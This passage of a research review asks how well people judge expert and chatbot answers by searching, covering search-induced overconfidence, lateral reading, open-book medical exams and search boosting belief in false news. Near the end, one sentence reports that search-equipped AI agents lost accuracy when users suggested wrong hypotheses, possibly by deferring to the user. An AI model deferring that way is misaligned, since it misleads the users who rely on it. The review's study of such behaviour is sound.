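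Search may increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* describes a test of 33 doctors training in emergency medicine, who were told to answer only if confident enough to act on the answer with a patient. Without help, they averaged 32% right, 28% wrong and 40% unsure. They then used Google on the questions they had got wrong or been unsure about, and averaged 59% right, 33% wrong and 8% unsure.

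On those retested questions, about 59% of the original responses had been "unsure" and about 41% had been wrong. Using Google eliminated most of the "unsure" responses but reduced wrong answers by only about a fifth, leaving the doctors confidently wrong on a third of the questions.

Most clinicians also have less time than these experiments allowed. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues found that under time pressure, searching the literature did less to help clinicians make accurate clinical decisions, and clinicians felt less confident and more stressed.

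### Knowing a subject and judging a source

Judging whether a website is trustworthy may be a separate skill from knowing a field. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they evaluated websites and looked up social and political questions.

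In one task, participants compared pages from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, while the American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away from it. Both sites look professional, so a reader who stays on them can easily miss the difference.

Historians and students often stayed on an unfamiliar site, where official-looking logos and web addresses misled them. Fact-checkers scanned the page briefly, then opened new tabs to see what other sources said about the organisation behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

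The historians had years of practice in questioning documents, but this did not reliably help them judge unfamiliar websites. The tasks were outside the historians' own fields, so the comparison does not show that subject knowledge is unimportant. A paediatrician would probably have recognised the two organisations at once.

Lateral reading can be taught fairly quickly. Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues tested a course of six 50-minute lessons in an American school district, comparing 271 high school students who took the lessons with 228 in matched classes that did not. The students who took the lessons improved more at judging the credibility of online material. Breakstone and colleagues also added similar lessons to an online university course on nutrition. Those students scored higher and read laterally more often after the lessons than before, but the researchers did not compare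 them with students who had not taken the lessons.

These trials measured how well students judged sources, which is only part of judging an expert answer. Lateral reading could help the man looking up riluzole discover that a website belongs to a clinic selling an unproven treatment, or find a reliable summary of the drug's trials. But to work out what the results mean for his mother, he would need to know whether her illness resembles that of the patients in those trials, and her neurologist is much better placed to judge that.

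## What people learn from a search session

The man looking up riluzole might hope to learn enough about his mother's disease in one evening to judge the drug trials for himself. Researchers in a field called search as learning measure how much people learn from searching, usually by testing them before and after.

### Testing people before and after they search

Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues (2018) recruited 500 people through a crowdsourcing platform, where workers do short online tasks for pay, and gave each person one of ten topics, such as altitude sickness, tornadoes or the American Revolutionary War. *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, describes the procedure. Workers first took a test on their topic, marking statements as true, false or "I don't know", and the researchers encouraged them not to guess. They then searched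 the web with a tool built on Microsoft's Bing, and took a final test once they felt they had found what they needed. A worker's knowledge gain was the second score minus the first.

Three of the researchers summarise the results in *Detecting, Understanding and Supporting Everyday Learning in Web Search* (2018). What people were asked to find out affected the queries they typed and how they moved between pages, but had no direct effect on how much they learned. On average, people learned more about topics they knew less about beforehand.

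Part of that pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who starts with 8 out of 10 can gain only two points. Some researchers therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (highest possible score − score before)

A person who goes from 2 to 5 out of 10 gains three points, or 38% of the points they could have gained, while someone who goes from 7 to 9 gains only two points, but 67% of what they could have gained. The first person learned more in points and the second learned more in percentage terms, so whether beginners learn most from searching depends on the measure.

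Normalised gain measures progress towards a perfect test score, which is not the same as closing the gap with an expert. A doctor who treats altitude sickness knows far more than a short list of true-or-false statements can cover, so a worker could get every statement right and still know much less than the doctor.

The first test can also affect what people learn. In *Searching to Learn with Instructional Scaffolding* (2021), crowd workers rated how well they knew ten concepts from each of several topics, searched for information on the topic they knew least about, and then answered questions about that topic's ten concepts. They had seen the terms they would be tested on before they searched, much as someone checking a chatbot's answer starts with the terms in it. These experiments may therefore be a better guide to how well people judge an answer than to how well they answer unaided.

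Choosing each person's weakest topic also picks out scores that are low partly through bad luck, as with the GPQA Diamond questions. Some of those scores would rise on a second test even if nobody had learned anything.

### Remembering, explaining and applying

Someone who looks up why cloudy nights are warmer than clear ones may remember afterwards that clouds trap heat. To explain the effect, they would need to know that the ground loses heat as infrared radiation, and that clouds absorb some of it and send part of it back down. Applying the explanation would mean working out something the page didn't mention, such as that frost is more likely under a clear sky.

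Education researchers often rank cognitive abilities, with remembering at the bottom and evaluating and creating at the top. *Understanding user search processes across varying cognitive levels* (2019), a thesis on web search, calculates knowledge gain separately for each level. Most experiments cover only the lower levels. In one, workers needed some understanding to answer questions about ten concepts, but the researchers note that the tests required no application or synthesis.

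Studies of single search sessions have therefore mostly shown gains in people's knowledge of facts and terms. Few have tested whether people also get better at applying what they read. This is a serious gap here because judging an expert's answer usually means applying knowledge to a case that no page describes.

### Feeling more knowledgeable after searching

Searching also changes what people believe they know. In *Searching for explanations*, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) had two groups read the same explanations of everyday things, such as why golf balls have dimples (The Psychologist). One group had to find the explanations with a search engine, while the researchers gave the other group the text. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather, without looking anything up. The people who had searched gave themselves higher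 ratings.

In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out that Fisher and colleagues never tested whether people could give the explanations. The Fisher experiment shows that the groups' ratings differed, but not which group was wrong. The people who searched may have overrated themselves, or the others may have underrated themselves.

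*We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) summarises eight studies by Adrian Ward. People who had used Google on one quiz predicted that they would do better on a second quiz without it, but they did no better than people who hadn't used Google.

Ward thinks Google answers so quickly that people have no time to notice they don't know the answer themselves. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes one of the studies, in which the results took 25 seconds to appear. People who used the slow version were no more confident than people who had not used Google. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, also attribute searchers' added confidence to how quickly and easily search engines deliver answers.

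Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, suggest a different cause. They replicated the effect in four experiments. In the last, they showed some people a list of search results with short previews before giving them the explanations. These people had not searched, but they were as confident as those who had. The previews may have made the explanations feel familiar, and people may have mistaken that familiarity for knowledge. Familiarity explains confidence about the explanations more easily than confidence about unrelated subjects, so there may be more than one cause.

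Studies don't always find that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. In *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, Bittner and Storm (2021) found no conclusive evidence that it does.

Mattes and Pieschl studied a related kind of overconfidence, in the answers people write with web access. Their 166 participants had 15 minutes to explain things such as how tornadoes form, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and two raters marked the answers from 0 to 7 without knowing who had used the internet. The researchers subtracted the mark from the confidence rating, so a positive number means overconfidence.

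Before writing, people were overconfident by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale with the internet and 0.25 without it. Afterwards, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. Both differences are small, and they were statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is a test for an effect in one direction, and not in the usual two-sided test. The one-sided test was reasonable because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance.

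Participants then answered two more questions after seeing the raters' scoring scheme. A top mark required all the important elements of an explanation and how they depend on one another. This time, people who used the internet judged their answers roughly accurately. Their answers did not improve, so the scheme had lowered their confidence to match their performance. Mattes and Pieschl conclude that people are overconfident partly because they don't know what counts as a good explanation. For example, someone may be satisfied with "clouds trap heat" when the rater wants the whole mechanism.

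Overconfidence was much more marked in an experiment on health questions, *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*. Setting aside people who at first said they didn't know, there were 905 pairs of answers from before and after a search. Searching corrected 161 wrong answers and spoiled 47 right ones, which raised the share of right answers from 70% to 83%. But confidence rose whether or not people were right:

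| Share of answers given with high confidence | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61.6% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers | 55.3% | 82.0% |

In 108 cases people were wrong both times, and in just over half of these they said the search had made them more confident.

High confidence was a poor sign that an answer was right, both before and after searching. Low confidence, however, became a much better sign that an answer was wrong. Before searching, people were unsure of 45% of their wrong answers and 38% of their right ones, so their doubts meant little. After searching, they were unsure of 18% of their wrong answers and only 4.5% of their right ones. When lay raters still have doubts after a search, those doubts are worth taking seriously, though raters have no doubts about most of their wrong answers.

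### Learning from links and from AI summaries

Many people now read a summary written by a language model instead of opening several pages. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared the two in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They argue that summaries lead to shallower knowledge even when the main facts are the same, because readers don't have to find and combine the sources themselves (Digital Scholarship, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025).

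In experiments that Melumad describes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, participants used either a language model or ordinary web search to learn about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used a language model felt they had learned less, put less effort into the advice and wrote shorter, more generic texts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

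Advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who has just read a summary may see little point in repeating it, and so give thin advice without knowing any less. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that the early experiments used imaginary situations, although the results held when the topic mattered personally to participants. In samples this large, a statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter in practice.

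Other research on language models and learning is mixed. In an experiment described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine, but seemed to go into less depth. In another experiment, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but got lower test results than students using traditional methods. However, *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that associate using language models in education with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. These reviews do not contradict Melumad and Yun, because a student who uses a model throughout a course may get explanations and feedback that a single summary doesn't provide.

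In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) randomly assigned 96 vocational students to use generative AI alone, web search alone or both, and told all of them to verify what they found. The students then did a new task with a similar structure, which tested whether they could apply what they had learned (near transfer). The AI-only group finished fastest and trusted the task's results most, but checked and revised their answers least. The students with both tools did best on the new task, averaging 87, and 78% of them tried to check one source against another.

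Students who checked more tended to score higher, even after the researchers controlled for which tools the students had. That could mean checking helps, or that more able students check more.

The students did the new task straight away and kept their tools while doing it, so Ma and colleagues make no claim about lasting ability. The scores may reflect what students could do with the tools more than what they had learned. To measure what people retain, researchers would have to test them later without the tools. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), a study of chatbots and other learning sources, has a suitable schedule, with 90-minute sessions on three days and another session two weeks later.

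### From learning to judging

The people in these experiments learned about a subject, answered questions or wrote explanations, but none of them had to judge whether an expert's answer was right. Any conclusion about judging such answers is therefore an inference, and it depends on the kind of error in the answer.

Suppose a chatbot claims that clear nights are warmer than cloudy ones. Anyone who has read about the subject for five minutes will notice the mistake, because it contradicts what they just learned. Now suppose it claims that cloudy nights are warmer because clouds act as a lid and stop warm air from rising. The conclusion is right, but the mechanism is wrong, and the wording resembles what the reader remembers about clouds trapping heat. A reader who remembers only that phrase may well accept the explanation, and may feel surer of the subject than before the search.

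There is good evidence that people pick up facts and terms in a search session. The evidence that their confidence rises too much is weaker, because the effect is sometimes small or absent, though it was large for the health questions. It is plausible that people don't learn how to reason in the field. This would fit the biology novices, who made little progress after the first half hour, but search-as-learning experiments have seldom tested it. A direct test would have people search, close the browser and then pick the correct one of two explanations that both reach the right conclusion, only one of which has the right mechanism. Experts and people who had not searched would need to take the same test so that researchers could measure how much of the gap between them the session had closed.

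## What access to references adds in open-book examinations

People who search a subject pick up facts and terms, but experiments have seldom tested whether they can then apply them. Exams offer better evidence, because examiners have long argued over whether candidates should be able to look things up. Candidates in an open-book exam may consult notes, textbooks or an online reference, while those in a closed-book exam rely on memory. All the candidates have studied the field, so comparing the two formats shows what access to information adds for people who have some idea how to use it.

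### A certification exam with a medical reference

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in internal medicine and retests them during their careers. Many physicians complained that a closed-book exam was unlike practice, where they can look things up. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) therefore gave 825 physicians a trial version of the exam, randomly assigning them to a closed-book or open-book format with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes. The open-book groups could use UpToDate, an online reference that summarises medical evidence for doctors.

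Everyone answered the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60. Kuehn (2017), who covered the trial for Medscape, gives the time limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These were probably the limits for each module, because even the closed-book groups took more than two and a half hours to answer all 120 questions. If so, physicians with the usual time had about two minutes per question.

Examinees averaged 79 seconds per question without UpToDate and 110 seconds with it. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), they opened it for 45% of the questions. If they otherwise worked at the closed-book pace, each of those questions took an extra 69 seconds (31/0.45). Using UpToDate on every question would then have taken about 148 seconds per question, more than either time limit allowed. In a survey afterwards, only 54% said they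 had enough time to look things up.

Access to the reference probably changed few exam results. ABIM (2017) concluded that an open-book format would have minimal impact on the pass rate. The pass rate is an insensitive measure, however, because scores can rise by several points without many more people passing.

Lipner and colleagues also measured how well each question separated stronger physicians from weaker ones. They used item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer as a curve that rises with ability. In a common version of the model,

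P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the physician's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the curve rises. Discrimination averaged 0.34 in the closed-book groups and 0.39 in the open-book groups. Take two physicians, one a unit of ability above a question's difficulty and the other a unit below it. On this version of the model, the stronger one's chance of a right answer would be 17 percentage points higher without UpToDate and 19 points higher with it.

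Kuehn reports that the more skilled physicians seemed to gain more from the reference. The difference is small, but weaker candidates did not use the reference to catch up. The answers also fitted a single underlying ability in both formats, so the exam had not turned into a test of search skills.

These physicians had an easier search task than someone on the open web. Of those who answered the survey, 90% already used UpToDate at work, and none had to find a source or decide whether to trust it. The exam did not count towards certification, so they may have tried less hard than usual. ABIM had an interest in the outcome because it had announced open-book exams five months before the results came out.

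References made a clearer difference in a real exam. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) compares 546 physicians who took a subspecialty exam between 2013 and 2016, some with references and some without. After adjustment for their original certification scores, those with references averaged 534 points and those without averaged 473. Judging from the standard errors, this gap is about two thirds of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average physician above roughly three quarters of similar physicians without references.

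These physicians do not appear to have been randomly assigned, so differences between the exams or the candidates may explain part of the gain. Those with references were also about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

### Preparation, anxiety and different questions

Most earlier research found less benefit. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies from before mid-2013, 30 of them on exam performance. Scores typically either did not differ significantly or were higher in the closed-book exam.

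Students may study less when they expect to have references in an exam. The evidence was inconsistent, but where studies found a difference, students usually prepared more for closed-book exams. In the ABIM survey, 43% of the physicians said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam.

Students also seem to overestimate how much an open-book exam will calm them. Durning and colleagues found that students associated the format with less anxiety, but only a minority reported feeling less anxious. ABIM announced that having the reference reduced physicians' anxiety. But according to Kuehn, more than three quarters of the physicians said that it would, which is a prediction and not a report of how they felt.

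The effect on time was more consistent. In the three studies that measured it, open-book exams took 10% to 60% longer, and the 39% increase in the ABIM trial falls within that range. If examiners keep the total time fixed, they have to ask fewer questions, which makes the scores less reliable.

The review can't show how much a reference helps on a given question. Sherbino points out in *If access to Google is universal, should exams be open-“book”?* that examiners tend to write different questions for open-book exams, with more application and less recall. Equal scores on open-book and closed-book exams may therefore mean that the reference helped but the questions were harder. Few of the reviewed studies allowed internet searches, and only one included practising physicians.

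*Because Life Is Open Book* (Erlich, 2017) describes a two-part final exam that 599 medical students took at Tufts University. They averaged 82% on closed-book knowledge questions and 81% on patient cases, for which they could use the internet. For each case, they had to recommend what to do, cite a source and rate the strength of the evidence. They could hardly have done that from memory, so the similar averages do not mean that the internet added nothing.

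### Finding a dose and choosing a treatment

Suppose an exam asks for the maximum daily dose of a blood pressure drug. A candidate who has never heard of the drug can look up the number in a reference. The next question describes a man with high blood pressure, asthma, gout and too much potassium in his blood, and asks which of four drugs suits him. One can worsen asthma, another can bring on gout and a third can raise his potassium further.

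The reference contains all of these warnings, but on four pages. At about 70 seconds a lookup, checking every drug would take nearly five minutes. A doctor who sees at once which details matter may need to confirm only one. Durning and colleagues argue more generally that physicians need knowledge to guide a search and to combine what they find with what they have seen before.

A layperson with half an hour might still solve this example, because one warning is enough to rule out each wrong option. In many real cases every drug has some drawback, and someone has to decide which matters most for the patient, because a drug's page doesn't contain that answer.

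Al-Sharbatti, Hamdy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of access to electronic resources during examination*, directly compared lower-order questions (recall or comprehension) with higher-order ones (such as application), as classified by teachers. They gave 390 medical and dental students in the United Arab Emirates exams in two halves, with equal time and numbers of questions. Students could use online resources, including Google, only in the second half.

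| Exam | Lower-order, without → with resources | Higher-order, without → with resources |
|---|---|---|
| Oral surgery | 56.8% → 65.7% | 56.8% → 57.6% |
| Orthodontics | 75.1% → 76.3% | 55.7% → 58.0% |
| Final dental exam | 57.9% → 56.5% | 64.1% → 63.5% |
| Respiratory system | 50.4% → 68.6% | 49.6% → 51.1% |
| Final medical exam | 78.8% → 86.5% | 55.8% → 53.8% |

Scores on lower-order questions rose by 8 to 18 points in three of the exams, while none of the changes on higher-order questions was statistically significant. Because the same students sat both halves on the same day, differences in ability or preparation can't explain the pattern. But the halves contained different questions, and the open-book half always came second, so slightly harder questions or tiredness could have hidden a modest gain.

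Scores on higher-order questions did rise with internet access at Imperial College London, where the pandemic forced examiners to move a second-year medical exam online. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared the closed-book exam of 2019 with the open-internet exam of 2020. The average score rose from 72% to 86%. Scores rose from 73% to 89% on recall questions and from 70% to 84% on questions that required understanding or application.

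Davies and colleagues conclude that access helped more with recall than with higher-order questions. The odds of a right answer did rise more for recall, but the two gains are almost the same in percentage points. Most of the higher-order questions tested whether students understood a concept, which a good web page can explain, and very few asked them to apply anything. The two years also had different students and mostly different questions, and nobody supervised the students at home, so some of the gain may have come from an easier paper or from conferring. When Imperial made the same change for final-year students, whose course concentrates on clinical decisions, the median mark did not change.

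All of these candidates had to find the right page themselves. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, removed that step by giving primary care physicians the relevant drug labels. The physicians answered 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, first without any reference and then with the labels. Pharmacists had rated the difficulty of each question.

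The labels raised the physicians' accuracy from 46.6% to 67.4% on the easier questions, closing 39% of the gap to a perfect score, but only from 41.5% to 47.8% on the harder ones, closing 11%. Even with the right document, the physicians got more than half of the harder questions wrong. Google's medical AI system AMIE, which could retrieve drug information for itself, gained 21 points on the easier questions and 7 on the harder ones. Slow searching therefore can't be the only reason references add so little on hard questions.

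### Open-internet exams and AI tools

Since 2022, ABIM has offered physicians an assessment that they can take at home, a few questions at a time. ABIM reports that in 2026, 85% of those due for assessment chose it over the traditional exam taken every ten years. Physicians can consult any resource they use in practice, except another person. ABIM raised the time limit from four minutes a question to five after some physicians complained that four limited how much they could learn. On average, though, physicians took just under two minutes a question under the old limit, according to the ACEhp Almanac, a publication on continuing medical education.

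These rules worked because physicians using a reference still had to decide what to look up. A language model can take the whole question and return an answer, so someone who doesn't know which details about the patient matter can still answer correctly.

In December 2025, ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025) warned physicians against copying an entire question into an AI tool. Two months later, ABIM's president wrote in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (McDonald, 2026) that ABIM had temporarily suspended a small number of physicians for breaking its rules on sharing questions. In a few more serious cases, it had cancelled the assessment and required a supervised exam instead.

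ABIM says it is concerned that shared questions give later candidates an unfair advantage. McDonald's wording rules out pasting in the full text of a question, but not all use of AI. A physician who asks a chatbot whether a drug worsens gout must still have noticed that the gout matters.

Other examiners decide which resources to allow based on the stakes. Queen's University's *Open Book Policy*, which covers its medical degree in Canada, permits AI and all other electronic resources only in low-stakes work such as quizzes and team assignments. ABMS's *AI's Potential to Transform Assessments*, from the umbrella body for American specialty boards, says the boards are dealing with concerns about people using AI to cheat on at-home assessments like ABIM's.

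### From trained candidates to laypeople

None of these exams has scores for laypeople, with or without a reference, so we can't use them to estimate how much access would narrow the gap between laypeople and experts. Laypeople miss more questions than doctors do, so they have more to gain. They may also correct some of their misses very easily, because they miss questions that doctors find trivial and that can be answered from one line of a drug label. On questions about treatment, they would probably correct a smaller share of their misses than doctors would, since they are less likely to know which facts matter.

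Exam results differ on who gains most from references. *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance*, an older study of a paediatrics exam, found that medical students scored significantly higher with books while practising paediatricians did not, perhaps because the paediatricians already knew most of what was in the books. In the ABIM trial, by contrast, the stronger physicians seemed to gain more. Even the medical students had some medical training, so neither result necessarily applies to people with none.

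The physicians with the drug labels provide the most useful warning for a layperson checking a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot recommends one of four drugs for the man with asthma and gout, everything it wrote about that drug may match the label, but the layperson would still have to notice if it had ignored the man's potassium.

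## Searching to check whether a claim is true

The physicians in Liévin and colleagues' experiment had the right drug label, but someone who checks a claim on the open web has to find a source first, and the pages that come up may repeat the claim. Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies nevertheless encourage people to look up news stories they find suspicious. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, and found that people who followed it became more likely to believe false stories.

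### Five experiments with news articles

In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 3,006 US residents and showed each person three articles published within the previous 48 hours. They asked a randomly chosen group to search online before rating each article. The control group was not asked to search but was free to do so. Participants rated each article's central claim as true or as false or misleading, or said they could not determine which. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer.

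People were instructed to find evidence for or against the claim from another source, using keywords in a search engine or on a site they trusted. If they found nothing from a trusted source, they were to look for relevant evidence anywhere, even on sites they distrusted. That last instruction could have led some of them to poor sites, but the effect was similar in an additional experiment with differently worded instructions.

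Aslett and colleagues found that asking people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. They also describe this as a 19% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 30% to about 36%.

| Experiment | People who rated a false article | Rise in "true" ratings of false articles | Rise in "true" ratings of true articles |
|---|---|---|---|
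| 1. Separate groups, new articles | 1,748 | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | 1,010 | 7.1 points | 2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, with the same articles months later | 982 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4. As in 2, with new articles about COVID-19 | 386 | 6.7 points | 3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, new articles, browser data | 1,072 | 10.7 points | 15 points |

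In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their verdict to false. That experiment had no comparison group that rated articles twice without being asked to search, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look. But the first and fifth experiments compared separate groups and also found that searching increased belief in false articles.

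Searching made people more willing to believe true articles too, so whether it helps overall depends on what they look up. Suppose a rating counts as right if it calls a true article true, or if it does not call a false article true. If a share t of the articles are true, the gains and losses in the first experiment balance when

7.2t = 5.7(1 − t)

which gives t = 44%. Searching would improve the total score of someone who checked a larger share of true articles than that. With the figures from the second experiment, the share would have to exceed 77%. Most news that people read is true, but they presumably look up the stories they doubt, and more of those will be false.

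The benefit for true articles was large when they came from little-known or disreputable sites, but small or absent in most of the experiments when they came from mainstream outlets, whose stories most people already believed. In related experiments described in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, encouraging people to search also raised belief in both false and true news. Reading the full article instead of just the headline and opening, or knowing its source, did help people tell true news from false.

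The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are less certain than an exam's answer key. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, searching still tended to increase false belief, but the main effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. The effect was weakest for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false.

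### How a search can lead to pages that repeat the claim

In the fifth experiment, people installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. The researchers judged the sites by their scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 for credibility and transparency. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one site scoring below 60, which NewsGuard considers unreliable, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one.

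People whose search results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than the control group, who were not asked to search. Those who saw only highly rated sites were about as likely to believe them as the control group. This comparison can't show that the results caused the beliefs, because people chose their own queries, and those already inclined to believe an article may have searched differently. More people also dropped out of the search group (62%) than the control group (20%), though those who remained in each were similar in age, income and other measured traits.

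One of the articles had a headline claiming that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. If a reader copies the headline into Google, the best matches come from sites promoting the same story, because reliable outlets that write about food shortages have no reason to use the phrase "engineered famine". The reader sees several sites that agree and takes them for independent confirmation, although they may have copied one another, like the health sites in Goldman's problem. In the experiment, 63% of searches containing "engineered famine" returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered".

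About 9% of queries about false articles were an exact copy of the headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The original article sometimes appeared in the results, but after the researchers excluded it, the figures were still 57% and 18%. Exact copies are too rare to explain most of the problem, though, since by these figures they made up only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site. Other readers probably searched for a distinctive phrase from the article, as with the famine story.

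*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which relevant information is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Breaking news often creates one. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were trying to link the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek covered the rumour under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", but search results cut off the last four words.

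Reliable search results about a false story can remain scarce well beyond the first few days. Aslett and colleagues' third experiment used the same articles as the second, three to five months later, and the effect was almost as large. Many false stories are never fact-checked, so a later search may find nothing reliable.

Search engines could warn people about data voids, as Google did for a time. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. In October 2023, Google warned of low-quality results for about 0.02% of them. By September 2024 the warnings had disappeared, though the results were no better overall. A model that the researchers trained to recognise such results found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked. People therefore can't assume that results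 without a warning are sound.

People might do better with different search habits. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the queries from the fifth experiment. People who correctly rejected a false article had made slightly more queries (1.8 on average, against 1.5), and their queries shared fewer words with the headline. Later queries in a session also tended to return better sites. But some people may have searched longer because they already doubted the article.

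Elsweiler and colleagues tested whether people could learn better search habits from a simple tip. They asked 200 people to check a false article and showed most of them one of four search tips. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the results people found. Of the people told to read all the results before writing a query, 78% identified the article as false, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. This difference could easily be chance, because each group had only about 40 people. The other three groups with tips did worse than the group without one.

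### How beliefs shape queries

Even without a headline to copy, a searcher's own opinion can influence the results. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, can affect both the questions people ask and how they weigh the answers. Leung and Urminsky (2025) focus on the questions in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, which reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

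Suppose someone wants to check the claim that caffeine is good for your health. In one study, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google with one of three queries, then asked for their opinion on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant healthier:

| Query | Leaning | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| caffeine health benefits | For the claim | 5.06 |
| caffeine health benefits and risks | Neutral | 4.43 |
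| caffeine health risks | Against the claim | 3.51 |

The researchers assigned the queries at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been similar. The wording of the queries alone does not seem to explain the difference either, because people who saw identical results under the three queries did not differ in their opinions. In a further experiment, 52% of students who had searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

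The queries people write themselves are much less one-sided than these. Across six topics, between 9% and 34% of people's queries favoured one side, and the correlation between their beliefs and the direction of their queries ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, but prior belief still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the direction of their queries. Only 8% of these people said they had written a query to confirm what they believed, so most of the bias was probably unintentional.

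Leung and Urminsky then tested ways to reduce the effect. Asking people to search a second time did not help, though only 130 people took part in that test. When people were asked, before searching, to imagine how the opposite query might change their beliefs, the difference between the "benefits" and "risks" groups roughly halved, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the search tool required less of the user. The researchers built a search engine that mixed the results for a person's own query with those for a neutral one. People who used it formed different opinions from those who saw only the results for their own query. A chatbot told to cover several perspectives also produced different opinions from one told to give the most relevant answer. People found the broader results and answers just as useful and relevant.

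These studies measured whether opinions changed but didn't test whether they became more accurate. A balanced answer suits caffeine, which has both benefits and risks. But Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that when a claim is simply false, adding results from the other side could show people misinformation that their own queries would have avoided.

The problem remains when an AI does the searching. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that giving AI agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched lowered their accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points. The agents may have been deferring to the user who suggested the hypothesis, but someone who asks an agent to confirm a mistaken belief could be misled either way.

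### From fresh news to settled questions

Most technical questions an AI answers are not about recent news, and many have answers that experts agree on and textbooks or reference works cover. Searching should therefore mislead people less often than it does with recent news, particularly as the effect in Aslett and colleagues' experiments was weakest where fact-checkers agreed. Searching can also make people more sceptical of a false claim. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and the average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already found the videos fairly unconvincing before searching, which may have led them to search more critically.

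But search results can be misleading even when a question is settled. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. The correct answers came from Cochrane Reviews, which systematically combine the results of clinical research. Each student answered for two treatments without search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, which the researchers had set up so that either eight were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse.

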